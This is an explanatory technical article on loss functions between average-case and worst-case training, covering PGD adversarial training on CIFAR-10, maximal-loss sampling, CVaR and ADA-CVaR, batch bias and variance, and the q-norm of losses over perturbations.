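# Loss functions between the average case and the worst case in adversarial training

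## Training on the average loss and training on the worst

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool by training it on inputs that an attack has altered to make it fail. The method grew out of the discovery that changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly. Ordinary training keeps a model's average error low, while adversarial training keeps its error low on the worst alteration the attack can find. A range of loss functions falls between the two, giving bad cases more weight than an average does but less than a maximum does. Most of these functions have one adjustable number.

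### Losses and gradient weights

A loss measures how wrong a model is on one example. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 13.5% has a loss of 2.0. Training also needs a rule for combining the losses on many examples into a single number. Hu, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning*, call the loss on one example the individual loss and the combined number the aggregate loss. Choosing between the average case and the worst case means choosing an aggregate loss, and the individual loss can stay the same.

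If four losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0, their mean is 0.675 and their maximum is 2.0. The goal is to lower the mean in average-case training and the maximum in worst-case training.

Training lowers the chosen number by gradient steps. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and a gradient step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole data set at every step would take too much computation, so the training algorithm computes it on a batch, which is a small random sample of examples.

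Now let $F$ be any smooth rule that combines the losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ into one number. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the parameters $\theta$ is a weighted sum of the gradients of the separate losses:

$$\nabla_\theta F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \nabla_\theta \ell_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \ell_i}.$$

The factor $w_i$ is the gradient weight of example $i$. For the mean it is $1/n$, so each of the four losses above has a weight of 25%. For the maximum it is 100% on the loss of 2.0 and zero on the other three. The maximum has a kink wherever two losses tie for largest, but the formula holds away from ties. The weights also show how much lowering one loss lowers the mean or the maximum. Lowering any one of the four losses by 0.04 lowers the mean by 0.01, but lowering the first three doesn't change the maximum.

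Choosing an aggregate loss therefore comes down to choosing weights. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, work this out for one of the families between the extremes, the tilted loss, where the weights start out equal and move towards the largest losses as the adjustable number grows. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, get to weights from the other end. They rewrite the maximum as a contest over them:

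$$\max_i \ell_i = \max_{p} \sum_{i} p_i \ell_i,$$

where the $p_i$ are non-negative and add up to one. The sum is largest when all the weight sits on the worst example. Limit how far $p$ may stray from equal weights, and the answer falls somewhere between the mean and the maximum.

An example's effect on the model depends on its gradient as well as its weight. With cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's score for the correct label has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is now the probability of that label. This is about 0.10 for the loss of 0.1 and 0.86 for the loss of 2.0. So even with the equal weights of the mean, the derivative for the hard example is about nine times as large as for the easiest one.

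### Random noise, attacks and the min-max problem

To train for robustness, a developer must first define the perturbation set, the changes the model should withstand. A common choice for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, allows every pixel value to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a limit usually written as 8/255.

The milder way to use such a set is to train on random noise drawn from it. Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label, $\delta$ for a perturbation and $L$ for the individual loss. Random-noise training solves

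$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \mathbb{E}_{\delta} \big[ L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \big] \Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, the outer one over examples and the inner one over random perturbations. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, trace this technique back to work by Holmstrom and Koistinen in 1992. It is cheap, because one random draw per image per step is enough.

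Adversarial training replaces the inner average with a maximum. The standard formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who place it in a tradition of min-max problems going back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big],$$

with $S$ the perturbation set. The inner problem is an attack on the current model, and the outer problem is to find parameters that do well in spite of it.

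Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so training relies on an approximate attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the perturbation set. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the parameters held still, and moves each pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Any pixel that has gone more than 8 from its original value goes back to the limit; this is the projection. In symbols, with step size $\alpha$ and projection $\Pi_S$, each round does

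$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_S\big(\delta + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big).$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran seven rounds of PGD with a step size of 2, then used the altered image, with its original label, in an ordinary gradient step on the parameters. When they trained with a single large attack step instead of several small ones at this size of perturbation, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of images that the one-step attack produces, but had no robustness to PGD.

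Adversarial training looks for the worst perturbation, holds it fixed, and differentiates the loss as though the perturbation did not depend on the parameters. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this for continuously differentiable functions when the perturbation is the true maximiser. Neither condition quite holds here, since common network components have kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum, so the case for the method is empirical. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training, and when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. Still, the "worst case" in adversarial training means the worst that the attack found. Their CIFAR-10 model classified 50.0% of test images correctly under the seven-step attack and 45.8% when the attack ran for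 twenty steps.

### Two places for a maximum

The min-max formula takes the maximum loss over the perturbations of each example, then averages these maxima over the examples. Standard adversarial training is thus a worst-case method for perturbations but an average-case method for the data set. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler instead leave the inputs unperturbed and minimise the largest loss over the training examples.

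The four values from the running example show how much the placement matters. Suppose they belong to two images with two perturbations each. The losses are 0.1 and 0.2 for the first image and 0.4 and 2.0 for the second.

| Over perturbations | Over images | Objective | Weights on 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean | mean | 0.675 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |
| maximum | mean | 1.1 | 0%, 50%, 0%, 50% |
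| mean | maximum | 1.2 | 0%, 0%, 50%, 50% |
| maximum | maximum | 2.0 | 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% |

The top row shows random-noise training, and the second row shows standard adversarial training. In this example, adversarial training puts half its weight on a loss of 0.2, which comes from an image that the model already handles well under either perturbation.

Any rule between the mean and the maximum can also combine losses over either the examples in a data set or the perturbations of a single example. Li and colleagues apply the tilted loss to examples, while Robey and colleagues give the same formula for perturbations. The mathematics carries over, but the reasons for using it differ. Emphasising the worst perturbations guards against an attacker or an unlucky disturbance. Giving more weight to the worst examples helps with rare kinds of input but makes training vulnerable to bad data. Shalev-Shwartz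 and Wexler point out that a single outlier can make the minimiser of the maximum loss meaningless. A mislabelled photograph may well remain the worst example for as long as the model classifies it correctly. Small perturbations of a correctly labelled photograph do not carry this risk, provided that they leave its true label unchanged.

The word "norm" also causes confusion, because it can refer to the perturbation set or to the loss. A norm measures size, and one norm fixes the shape of the perturbation set. The limit of 8/255 on every pixel is a ball in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest single change. Another common set is a ball in the $\ell_2$ norm, which measures a perturbation by its straight-line length. A different norm can be applied to the loss values. The q-norm of the loss, one of the families between the average and worst case, is the mean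 at $q = 1$ and approaches the maximum as $q$ grows without limit. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) proposed it for this purpose in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, and warn in a footnote that the two uses of norms are unrelated. One can take the mean loss over an $\ell_\infty$ ball, which is training on uniform noise, or the maximum loss over an $\ell_2$ ball. In the phrase "$\ell_\infty$ adversarial training", the symbol describes the perturbation set, and "adversarial" means that training uses the maximum loss over that set.

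### What each extreme costs

In *PRBench* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in many ways, including ordinary training, uniform-noise training and PGD training. The table gives three measures. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered test images. AutoAttack accuracy is the accuracy under a standard combination of four attacks. The third measure is the average chance that a test image the model classifies correctly is still classified correctly after random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel (close to 8/255) is added.

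| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Still correct under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% |

Noise training barely affected clean accuracy and gave no protection against a deliberate attack. PGD training stopped nearly half of the attacks, but it lowered clean accuracy by eleven points and took ten times as long per pass through the data.

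Rice and colleagues measured the average loss of CIFAR-10 models under uniform noise and under a PGD attack with the same limit on each pixel. A noise-trained model had a loss of 0.405 under noise and 14.240 under attack. A loss of 14 on a single image means that the model gives the correct label a probability below one in a million. A PGD-trained model had losses of 0.733 under noise and 1.411 under attack. Compared with noise training, PGD training cut the worst-case loss, as measured by the attack, to about a tenth and raised the average loss under noise by about 80%.

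Better methods have reduced the drop in clean accuracy since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 95.2% to 87.3%, but they have not eliminated it. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 published robust models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, the robust models averaged 7.59 points less clean accuracy than ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture. Across the four combinations of data set and perturbation set, the average gap ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 had 93.6% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier, and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. About half of the baselines come from a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but this hardly matters for CIFAR-10, where the exact matches alone give a gap of 7.92 points.

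Training on the worst case has drawbacks partly because the task is harder. A robust classifier has to put the whole box of allowed perturbations around each training image on the right side of its decision boundary, rather than just the image itself, and this can require a much more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every input, although the same networks could learn the ordinary task.

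Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on where the perturbations come from. An attacker picks the worst one available, so training should minimize the maximum loss, and a low maximum would be a guarantee over the whole perturbation set. Camera noise isn't chosen to exploit a model's weaknesses. For such cases, Rice and colleagues object that the maximum can overstate the danger from regions so small that a random perturbation practically never lands in them, while the mean can miss regions that are small but not negligible. The worst case isn't useful for Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, because the worst perturbation may lie arbitrarily far from the original image. They think people very likely want robustness to mean something between the mean and the maximum. This is a judgement about users' needs, not a measurement, and someone defending a system against a capable attacker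 could reasonably disagree.

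## Minimising the largest losses in a data set, and why this is slow and noisy

Training on the worst perturbation makes sense when an attacker will look for it. No attacker chooses the examples in a data set, so minimising the largest loss over examples needs a different justification. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler argue that it helps a model handle rare kinds of input.

Their example is face detection, where a model must decide whether a small crop of a photograph shows a face. It can learn from typical crops that a face is an ellipse with eyes, a nose and a mouth. But typical crops don't show it how to classify a watermelon, which has the ellipse and something like eyes but no nose or mouth. If such misleading crops make up 0.5% of the data, a model with an average error of 0.5% could get every one of them wrong. To do well on them, a developer has to push the training error far below 0.5%,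 and the surest way is to train the model until it classifies every training example correctly.

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler argue that minimising the largest losses can be worthwhile even though a training set is only a sample. The usual objection is that tiny differences in training error disappear in the sampling noise when the model meets new data, but they reply that this argument compares upper bounds that are often loose. They also prove that a few rare examples can be enough to find a good model, because typical examples rule out most candidates and the rare ones are needed only to choose between those that remain. The proof assumes that each remaining model either does well on rare inputs or fails on a sizeable share of them, say an eighth. They acknowledge that real data won't always meet this condition.

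### Expensive steps and wasted steps

Worst-case training is slow for one reason when the maximum runs over perturbations and for another when it runs over examples.

Maximising the loss over perturbations is slow because of the attack. An ordinary training step runs the network forward once to get the loss and backward once to get the gradient. Each round of PGD needs its own forward and backward pass, so seven rounds and the final parameter step need eight of each. The rounds can't run in parallel, because each starts from the image that the previous one produced. Training with a single-step attack would need only two forward and backward passes, but it gave Mądry and colleagues no robustness to PGD. Although each PGD training step is slow, the computation isn't wasted, because every example in the batch contributes a gradient.

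Minimising the largest loss in a data set wastes most of the computation, because only the worst example contributes to the gradient, and finding it requires running the model on every example. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, an exact method would compute 50,000 losses to take one gradient step on one image, after which a different image might be the worst. With batches of 128, one pass through the training images takes 391 batches, and only one of them contains the worst image.

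Using the largest loss in each batch as a shortcut usually underestimates the largest loss in the data set, and never overestimates it. With the four losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0 again, the six possible batches of two have largest losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.0. These average 1.17, below the true maximum of 2.0. The means of the same six batches average exactly 0.675, the mean of all four losses. Random batches work so well for average-case training because their gradients are also right on average.

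Training on the largest loss in each batch therefore minimises a compromise between the mean and the maximum loss, and the batch size determines how close it is to each. In the example, the four losses, from smallest to largest, get average weights of 0%, 17%, 33% and 50%. In a batch of 128 from 50,000 images, the largest loss belongs on average to about the 388th-worst image in the data set.

### Letting the losses choose the examples

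Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler get around the search by changing how training draws its examples. They treat the maximum as a game in which a sampler picks examples to make the loss high and a learner adjusts the model to make it low. The sampler keeps a weight for every example, starting with equal weights. Half the time it draws an example uniformly at random, and otherwise it draws in proportion to the weights. The learner takes an ordinary training step on the example. The sampler then multiplies the example's weight by

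$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta\,\ell_i}{p_i}\right),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss, $p_i$ is the probability with which the sampler drew this example, and $\eta$ is a small constant. Dividing by $p_i$ makes up for the fact that an unlikely example gets few updates. The uniform draws ensure that the sampler keeps checking examples that the model has already learned. The weights sit in a binary tree whose nodes store the sums of the weights below them, so a draw or an update touches about 16 levels for 50,000 examples instead of the whole list.

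Their theorem assumes that the learner's total loss stays below some number $C$ on any sequence of examples, however the sampler chooses it. With $m$ examples, on the order of $(m\log m + C)/\varepsilon$ steps are then enough to bring the loss on every example down to $\varepsilon$. This holds for an average over models saved at random moments during training, not for the final model. For a linear classifier on separable data, the number of steps is of order $m + C$ up to logarithms, compared with $mC$ for ordinary stochastic training. Deep networks have no guaranteed bound $C$, so the evidence that the method works for them is experimental.

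Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler trained a small convolutional network on about 250,000 crops. Their method classified every training crop correctly after 30 passes through the data, while ordinary training still got 0.13% wrong after 14,000 passes. At that error rate, only about one in twelve random batches of 64 contains a misclassified crop, whereas the weighted sampler is designed to include 32 in each batch. On new crops, their method had an error of 0.14%, compared with 0.35% for ordinary training.

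The test was favourable because the researchers first trained a network in the ordinary way and discarded every crop that it mislabelled. The network could fit all the remaining data, which therefore contained no wrong labels or outliers that were too hard to learn.

### Outliers and wrong labels

The sampler is counterproductive when the data contains a wrong label. If the model correctly classifies a mislabelled crop, the sampler keeps increasing that crop's weight, until it can make up about half of all draws.

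Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler offer two known remedies but test neither. One is to train on a small random sample of the data, in the hope of missing the outliers but catching some of the rare examples. With $k$ outliers among $m$ examples, they suggest drawing $m/(100k)$ of them, and their guarantee requires about 4,600 rare examples for each outlier. For 50,000 images with one wrong label, the sample would contain 500 images, and the full data set would need about 4,600 rare ones, nearly a tenth of the total. With ten wrong labels, the sample shrinks to 50 images. The guarantee is of little use for data with an ordinary rate of labelling errors.

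The other remedy is to ignore up to $K$ examples and minimise the largest loss among the rest. With $K = 1$, ignoring the loss of 2.0 in the running example lowers the objective to 0.4. Choosing the best examples to ignore is a hard combinatorial problem, so in practice the learner may instead subtract an allowance from each loss, with a limit on the total subtracted. The weakness is that the allowances depend only on the losses, so they go to whatever fits worst, which may be a wrong label or may be the watermelon.

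### The average of the worst fraction

A milder objective averages over several examples with the highest losses instead of using only the largest loss. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a risk measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. Here $\alpha$ is that fraction, not the step size of PGD. For the running example, the CVaR of the worst half is the average of 0.4 and 2.0, which is 1.2. At $\alpha = 100\%$ CVaR is the mean, 0.675, and at $\alpha = 25\%$ it is the maximum, 2.0.

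Finding the tail directly would mean computing and ranking all the losses. Curi, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, start from a formula that avoids this, which they trace to work by Rockafellar and Uryasev in 2000:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\tau}\left\{\tau + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\;\ell_i - \tau)\right\}.$$

$\tau$ is a threshold, and its best value is the loss at the edge of the tail. With $\alpha = 50\%$ and $\tau = 0.4$, only the loss of 2.0 exceeds the threshold, by 1.6, and the formula gives the correct value, $0.4 + 2 \times 1.6/4 = 1.2$. Thresholds of 0 and 1 are worse, giving 1.35 and 1.5. Since the formula contains a plain average over examples, training can adjust $\tau$ and the model together with gradient steps on random batches.

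CVaR is also the largest weighted average of the losses when no weight may exceed $1/(\alpha n)$. Minimising it is therefore a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the expected loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit. The cap limits the influence of any one wrong label. With 50,000 examples and $\alpha = 1\%$, no example can have more than 0.2% of the total weight. But if 1% of the labels are wrong, those examples could receive all of the weight. Robey and colleagues apply CVaR to the losses of a single example under random perturbations, rather than to the losses across a data set.

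The threshold formula gives gradients that are correct on average but vary widely from batch to batch. Examples below the threshold contribute nothing to the model's gradient, and training multiplies the gradient of each example above it by $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1\%$, a batch of 128 contains 1.28 tail examples on average. A batch has a $0.99^{128}$, or about 28%, chance of containing none, which leaves the model unchanged. About 14% of batches contain three or more tail examples, each with a gradient a hundred times as large as in average-case training.

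If all the individual gradients have about the same length $g$, their average squared length after this treatment is $\alpha \times (g/\alpha)^2 = g^2/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1\%$, that is a hundred times the value for the mean loss, so a developer would need batches of roughly 12,800 examples to get the same amount of noise as the mean loss gives with 128.

### Sampling from the tail

Curi and colleagues attribute the problem to sampling from the whole data set when training needs information about only a small part of it. Their algorithm, ADA-CVaR, extends the sampling game from the single worst example to the worst fraction of examples. Let $k$ be the number of examples in this tail, such as 500 out of 50,000 at $\alpha = 1\%$. The algorithm runs as follows.

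1. The sampler gives every example a weight of 1.
2. It turns the weights into drawing probabilities, none of them above $1/k$.
3. It draws an example or a batch with these probabilities.
4. The learner takes an ordinary gradient step on what the sampler drew, without the factor $1/\alpha$.
5. The sampler divides the loss of each drawn example by its probability, raises its weight exponentially in the result, and returns to the second step.

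The cap in the second step separates CVaR from the maximum. To enforce it, Curi and colleagues imagine drawing a set of $k$ examples, with each set's chance proportional to the product of its members' weights. The probability of drawing an example is then its chance of being in the set, divided by $k$. That chance can't exceed one, so the probability can't exceed $1/k$. The exact calculation is slow and numerically unstable for large data sets, so they use an approximation based on the same kind of tree that Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler use. Their method becomes the earlier one for the maximum when $k = 1$, and ordinary training when $k$ is the size of the data set.

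A hard example gains influence by appearing more often, while each of its gradients stays its normal size. Its extra weight therefore no longer comes from rare, very large steps.

After $T$ steps, the expected gap between the CVaR reached and the best possible CVaR is of order $\sqrt{N \log N / T}$ for $N$ examples, plus an error term for the learner. For 50,000 examples with losses between 0 and 1, the bound becomes informative only after about eleven passes through the data, ignoring constants. It also assumes that the learner comes close to the best model for any weighting of the examples. No efficient algorithm can guarantee this for neural networks in general, though gradient descent often works well in practice.

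The appendix to *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* gives test results for CIFAR-10. "Threshold formula" means training on the formula above with uniformly sampled batches, and the smoothed version rounds off the formula's kink.

| Training | Accuracy | Mean loss | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 94% | 0.24 | 2.49 |
| ADA-CVaR | 94% | 0.25 | 2.36 |
| Smoothed threshold formula | 86% | 0.32 | 2.79 |
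| Threshold formula | 59% | 1.32 | 2.02 |

ADA-CVaR lowered the CVaR by about 5% compared with ordinary training, without reducing accuracy. It took 7 passes to reach 85% accuracy on the training data, compared with 9 for ordinary training and 21 for the smoothed formula. The plain threshold formula never got above 70%. Both versions of the formula often caused numerical overflows at normal learning rates, so Curi and colleagues had to use much smaller rates.

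The least accurate model in the table has the lowest CVaR, and its predictions are close to uniform. A model that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of $\ln 10$, about 2.30, on every image, so its CVaR is also 2.30. This is lower than ADA-CVaR's 2.36, even though the model's predictions don't depend on the image. A low tail loss therefore doesn't by itself show that training has worked.

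ADA-CVaR did better when the class frequencies changed between training and testing. On eight small classification data sets, Curi and colleagues removed examples from the larger class until it made up 10% of the training data, and left the test data unchanged. Test accuracy averaged 62% for ADA-CVaR and 51% for ordinary training. Adding extra copies of the rare class to ordinary training raised its average to 57%, about half of ADA-CVaR's gain, but this requires knowing which class will be rare, which ADA-CVaR doesn't.

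*Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren, 2020) uses a simpler sampler. It stores the most recent loss of every training example and draws examples with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\beta \ell_i)$, which are the gradient weights of the tilted loss. The model takes an ordinary training step on each batch, and the sampler updates the stored losses of the examples in it. The stored losses go out of date as the model changes, so the method has an optional correction that multiplies each gradient by $\exp(\beta \times \text{change in loss})$, within fixed limits. In the paper's medical application, the bookkeeping added about 0.006% to the time of a training step.

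In a test on handwritten digits, with 99% of the 3s removed from the training data, the method raised accuracy on 3s by more than 15 points. The gains were smaller for outlining brain tumours in scans. On the hardest kind of tumour tissue, the average overlap with the experts' outlines rose from 73.0% to 74.5%, and the spread between the upper and lower quartiles narrowed from 15.6 to 13.8 points. For the tumour as a whole, the spread widened slightly. At $\beta = 1000$, close to the pure maximum, both the mean and the median overlap were worse than with ordinary training.

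### The bias and variance of a batch

Another way to handle small batches is to accept a biased estimate. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) analyses training that computes the CVaR of each batch as though the batch were the whole data set. With 128 examples and $\alpha = 1\%$, the worst example in the batch gets 78% of the weight and the second-worst gets the other 22%. Every batch therefore contributes to training, even if none of its examples belongs to the true tail.

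Like the batch maximum, the batch CVaR is too low on average. It is minimised over a threshold separately for each batch, which gives an average no higher than using one threshold for all batches. Levy and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most of order $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, where $n$ is the batch size and $B$ is the largest possible loss. For 128 examples and a 1% tail, $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ is 0.88, so the bound is almost uninformative. For 5,000 examples it is 0.14. If the losses are spread smoothly, without large jumps between neighbouring values, the shortfall shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/n$. The variance of the batch gradient is at most of order $G^2/(\alpha n)$, where $G$ is an upper bound on the length of a single gradient.

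Larger batches reduce the bias but require more computation per step. Multilevel Monte Carlo gets the same average gradient from far fewer examples. The average gradient for a large batch equals the average gradient for a small one plus a series of corrections for going from 10 examples to 20, from 20 to 40, and so on. At each step, the estimator computes the small-batch gradient and adds one randomly chosen correction, divided by the probability of choosing it. Corrections for smaller batches are chosen more often. Matching batches of 5,120 takes only 100 examples per step on average, but about one step in 256 uses all 5,120 and multiplies the correction by 256.

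In theory, this method needs on the order of $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ gradients to get within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest CVaR. Levy and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Average-case training needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the known guarantee for the threshold formula with uniform batches is $1/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$. At $\alpha = 1\%$, ignoring constants, the best method for the tail objective therefore needs 100 times as many gradients as average-case training, and the simplest needs up to 10,000 times as many. These rates assume convex losses, so they don't cover deep networks, but the results on bias and variance don't depend on convexity.

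Experiments by Levy and colleagues gave the opposite result. They trained linear classifiers on features that a pretrained network computed from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows how long each method took to get within 2% of the best training loss. The objective used in the table penalises squared departures from equal weights instead of capping the weights. Results with CVaR were similar.

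| Examples per step | Minutes | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 850 | 7 |
| 50 | 116 | 5 |
| 500 | 29 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 16.5 | 5 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 22 |
| Whole data set | 380 | 180 |
| Multilevel estimator | did not get there | did not get there |

The multilevel estimator removes a bias that turned out to be small, much smaller than the theoretical bounds allow. With batches of more than about ten examples, the models that minimised the batch objective were nearly as good on the true objective as the best models. Removing the bias therefore gained little, while the estimator's occasional huge corrections added variance that slowed training. The biased method also has the best possible rate when the loss is smooth and the bias shrinks quickly with batch size, and both conditions held in these experiments.

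Training on the worst reweighting helped the hardest cases, but how much depended on the data. On a set of 60,000 handwritten digits and 600 typed ones, it cut the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27% and barely changed the average loss. On ImageNet, accuracy in the ten worst classes rose by about four points, but average accuracy fell by about one point and average loss rose by up to 10%.

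### Recent work on variance and convergence

Papers since 2025 still identify high variance as a problem. *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization* (2025) observes that gradient variance typically grows as the tail narrows, so algorithms that enlarge their samples to control it need much more computation than average-case ones. *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) draws batches from a reference distribution and reweights the gradients to keep the estimate unbiased, which ADA-CVaR doesn't do.

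The initial value of the threshold $\tau$ also affects convergence. *Safe Start* (2026) minimises the CVaR of an investment portfolio whose best solution is known exactly. Gradient descent converged only with both variance reduction and a high initial threshold, about twice the loss at the edge of the tail. If the threshold starts at the average loss, about half of all outcomes lie above it, and the formula multiplies all of their gradients by $1/\alpha$. The portfolio is far simpler than a neural network, but training a network on the threshold formula can run into the same problem if $\tau$ starts too low.

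Researchers are also extending the theory to losses that are not convex. An example's gradient jumps when its loss crosses the threshold, so standard convergence proofs, which require smoothness, don't apply. *Non-asymptotic analysis of SGLD with discontinuous stochastic gradients* (2026) studies gradient descent with added random noise for this case, and aims for error bounds that stay useful as the number of assets in a portfolio grows.

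Standard adversarial training doesn't have the same trouble with rare examples, because it averages over the data set after maximising over perturbations. In the analysis of such training across several machines in *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025), the variance of the gradient is inversely proportional to the batch size, with no extra factor for a tail. Convergence is hard to prove because of the inner maximisation. *Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex Minimax Problems* (2025) lists known rates for a basic method that alternates between minimising and maximising steps. Reducing the gradient to size $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ gradient evaluations if the inner problem has a single, strongly curved peak, and $\varepsilon^{-8}$ if the peak may be flat. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore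 multiplies the work by 16 in the first case and by 256 in the second. An attack on a neural network generally has many peaks, and researchers have explored this case less, according to *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* (2026).

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, remove batch noise altogether by using the whole data set at every step. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the worst perturbation has an exact formula, and the adversarial loss on an example $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$ is

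$$\ln\!\big(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x \,+\, c\,\|w\|_1}\big),$$

where $c$ is the most that any input value may change and $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This sum has a kink wherever a weight is zero, and gradient descent can push small weights back and forth across it. In ordinary training of such a classifier, a large step size can speed up convergence, and after an unsettled start the loss falls steadily. Feng and Paudice prove that neither has to happen in adversarial training. For any number of steps $T$, they construct a data set on which the loss after $T$ steps is still above a fixed constant, whatever the step size, and on which the loss goes up again infinitely often.

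The construction is extreme, with a single example that has about $16T^4$ input values, or 1.6 billion for 100 steps. On any fixed data set that a linear classifier can separate robustly, the loss still goes to zero, roughly in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps. The theorem rules out a speed guarantee that covers every data set, but it doesn't predict how long training on photographs will take.

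Feng and Paudice also trained several kinds of neural network on CIFAR-10 and tracked the sharpness of the loss, meaning its greatest curvature with respect to the parameters. In ordinary training, the sharpness usually climbed to about 2 divided by the step size and stayed near that value. In adversarial training, it climbed at first and then drifted downwards. The ordinary pattern returned when random perturbations replaced the attack, so the difference comes from the attack and not merely from inputs that change at every step. These runs used the whole data set at every step, so larger batches or better sampling couldn't have removed the difference.

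## The q-norm of the loss over perturbations

Unlike CVaR, the q-norm has no threshold. All losses count, larger ones count for more, and the exponent $q$ sets how much more.

Rice and colleagues use the q-norm to combine the losses of one example under random perturbations. They raise each loss to the power $q$, average over the perturbations and take the $q$-th root:

$$\|L\|_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

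Here $\mu$ is the distribution of the random perturbations, such as the uniform distribution over the perturbation set. The full objective averages this norm over the examples.

At $q = 1$, the norm is the mean loss, and minimizing it is random-noise training. As $q$ grows, the norm approaches the largest loss, $M$. It can't exceed $M$, because no single loss does. If perturbations with a loss of at least $M - \varepsilon$ have a total probability of $v > 0$, the norm is at least $(M-\varepsilon)\,v^{1/q}$, and $v^{1/q}$ tends to 1 however small $v$ is. With cross-entropy, $v$ is always greater than zero because the loss changes continuously with the input, so perturbations near the worst one have losses close to $M$. A loss that only counts errors could jump at an isolated point, which would have zero probability and so wouldn't affect the norm.

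### Gradient weights

Take the losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0 again, this time as the losses of one image under four equally likely perturbations. At $q = 2$ their squares average 1.0525, and the square root is 1.03. The chain rule gives the gradient weight of perturbation $i$ out of $n$:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\ell_i}{\|\ell\|_q}\right)^{q-1}.$$

The weight is proportional to the loss to the power $q-1$. A loss equal to the norm gets the same weight as in average-case training, a larger loss gets more weight, and a smaller loss gets less.

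| $q$ | q-norm | Share of the weight on 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.675 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |
| 2 | 1.03 | 4%, 7%, 15%, 74% |
| 4 | 1.41 | 0%, 0.1%, 0.8%, 99.1% |
| 10 | 1.74 | 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% (rounded) |

The table gives each weight as a share of the total because the weights themselves add up to less than one. At $q = 2$, the loss of 2.0 has a weight of 0.49, and the four weights add up to 0.66. As $q$ increases, the weights approach the worst case faster than the norm does. At $q = 10$, nearly all the weight is on the largest loss, but the norm is still well below 2.0.

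The shares depend only on the ratios between losses, so doubling every loss doubles the norm but leaves the shares unchanged. In the tilted loss, which uses exponentials, the shares depend on the differences between losses instead.

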